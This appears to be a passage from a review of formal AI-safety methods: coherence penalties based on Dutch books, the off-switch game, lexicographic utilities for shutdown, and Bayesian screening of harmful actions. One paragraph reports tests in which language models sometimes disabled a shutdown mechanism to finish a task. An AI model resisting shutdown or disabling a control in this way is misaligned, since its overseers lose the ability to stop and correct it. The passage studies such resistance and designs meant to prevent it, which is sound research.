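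In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026), Daniel Dragonevskiy, an independent researcher, trained models with a penalty based on Dutch books. He argues that ordinary training can produce incoherence. Suppose that, in a model's training text, 80% of the formal writing about a claim asserts it and 80% of the casual writing denies it. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 80% in a formal context and 20% in a casual one. Both probabilities match the text, but a user's style is no evidence about whether the claim is true, and more data of the same kind would not close the gap.

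Finding every possible Dutch book is computationally intractable, so Dragonevskiy used simple ones that involve either a claim and its negation or the same claim posed in two question formats. Training penalised the model for the profit a bookmaker could guarantee from such bets.

In the first experiment, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, two of the four runs became coherent but lost accuracy. A model can avoid these Dutch books by giving every claim a probability of 50%, or by being very confident in a consistent set of falsehoods. Dragonevskiy then added a penalty based on the Brier score for claims with known answers. The table shows the guaranteed profit in cents per dollar staked, using the median for negations and the mean for question formats.

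| Training | Claim and negation | Two question formats |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on facts | 28.2 | 11.6 |
| With the accuracy penalty | 11.8 | 13.7 |
| With both penalties | 0.15 | 4.1 |

The Dutch book penalty accounts for all of the improvement across question formats, and accuracy on facts did not fall. But the combination that worked used known answers, and the main advantage of a coherence penalty is that it doesn't require them. With a 7-billion-parameter model, one of four runs still lost its accuracy, although a small follow-up with different settings avoided this.

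A low penalty can also be misleading. Before this training, the 7-billion-parameter model was almost perfectly coherent within a single question format, but almost certain of nearly everything. Dragonevskiy notes that logical bets cannot exploit someone who believes the earth is flat if that person's beliefs are coherent.

### Systems that stay uncertain about what people want

A coherent system with accurate beliefs can still have bad aims. Stuart Russell has proposed that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain about what they are, and learn about them from what people do. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied the effect of this uncertainty in the off-switch game, in which a robot can carry out its plan, do nothing, or defer to a person who can approve the plan or switch the robot off. Benavoli and colleagues develop the game further.

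Suppose the plan is worth 10 to the person if it is good and −10 if it is bad, and doing nothing is worth 0. The table shows the robot's expected utility.

| Robot's probability that the plan is good | Act at once | Defer to someone who is always right | Defer to someone who is wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8 |

Asking the person lets the robot check an action before taking it, much like running tests on code. If the person is always right, deferring is never worse than acting, and it is better whenever the robot is unsure. If the person makes mistakes, the robot has reason to defer only when it is unsure, and not always then, since it should still act when it is 95% sure. If asking takes time or effort, a robot that is certain will not defer even to someone who is always right.

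Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which a robot learned a person's utilities from 30 of that person's imperfect choices. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the utilities never deferred to the person, while robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

Uncertainty about human utilities gives a robot a reason to defer to people, but this safeguard weakens as the robot learns. That is reasonable if the robot is learning the right utilities, but a robot with a poor model of how people choose may become certain of the wrong ones and stop deferring. To prevent this, its designers would need to leave it uncertain about the model as well as about the utilities.

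Incomplete preferences cause a related problem. When people have to choose between options they can't compare, their choices look unreliable, which gives the robot less reason to defer. Benavoli and colleagues would let people say that two options are incomparable, and would represent their preferences with several utility functions. They prove that deferring to a reliable person is then never a dominated choice. However, the robot has more to learn and sometimes has no best option.

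### Giving shutdown absolute priority

Uncertainty about a plan may not be enough to make a system accept being switched off. Benavoli and colleagues cite tests in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, where developers put instructions that should take precedence.

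One solution is to give the robot a large bonus for obeying a shutdown order. If the bonus is 1,000 and each unfinished task is worth 100, the robot will obey with five tasks left but not with eleven. An infinite bonus would remove this problem, but every plan that obeyed would then have the same infinite value, so the robot could not tell a good one from a bad one.

Benavoli and colleagues instead use a two-part lexicographic utility. The robot first compares plans by whether they obey the person's order about shutdown, and considers the tasks only to break ties. No number of finished tasks can make up for disobedience, so the robot's preferences violate the continuity axiom. The first part has to depend on what the person ordered, because a robot that always preferred to be off would try to cause its own shutdown.

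Absolute priorities work badly when results are uncertain. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so a robot that put "do not kill" above everything else could never drive to fetch coffee. Benavoli and colleagues think shutdown is an easier case because the order to shut down is clear, and their model assumes that the robot can always obey it. But a real robot might be able to reduce the risk of missing a future order. If obedience always came first, the robot would abandon any amount of other work to remove a one-in-a-billion risk of a broken connection.

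The claim that safety requires lexicographic utilities seems too strong. If designers can limit how much a robot could gain by disobeying, a large enough finite bonus for obeying would also work, and the robot could still ignore negligible risks.

### Screening actions for harm

A system can also check an action for possible harm before carrying it out. Papamarkou and colleagues cite 2025 work by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues that uses Bayesian posteriors to set limits on harmful actions. The limits take account of cautious hypotheses that are still plausible given the evidence.

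Suppose a hypothesis with a 95% probability implies that an action is safe, and another with a 5% probability implies that the action has a 40% chance of causing serious harm. The average risk is 2%, so a screen that blocked actions with an average risk above 3% would allow it. But a screen that used the hypothesis predicting the highest risk, among those with a probability of at least 1%, would put the risk at 40% and block the action.

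Someone has to choose the probability below which the screen excludes a hypothesis. If this cut-off is too low, far-fetched hypotheses will block useful actions, and if it is too high, the screen will miss real dangers. The screen will also miss any harm that none of the listed hypotheses predicts.
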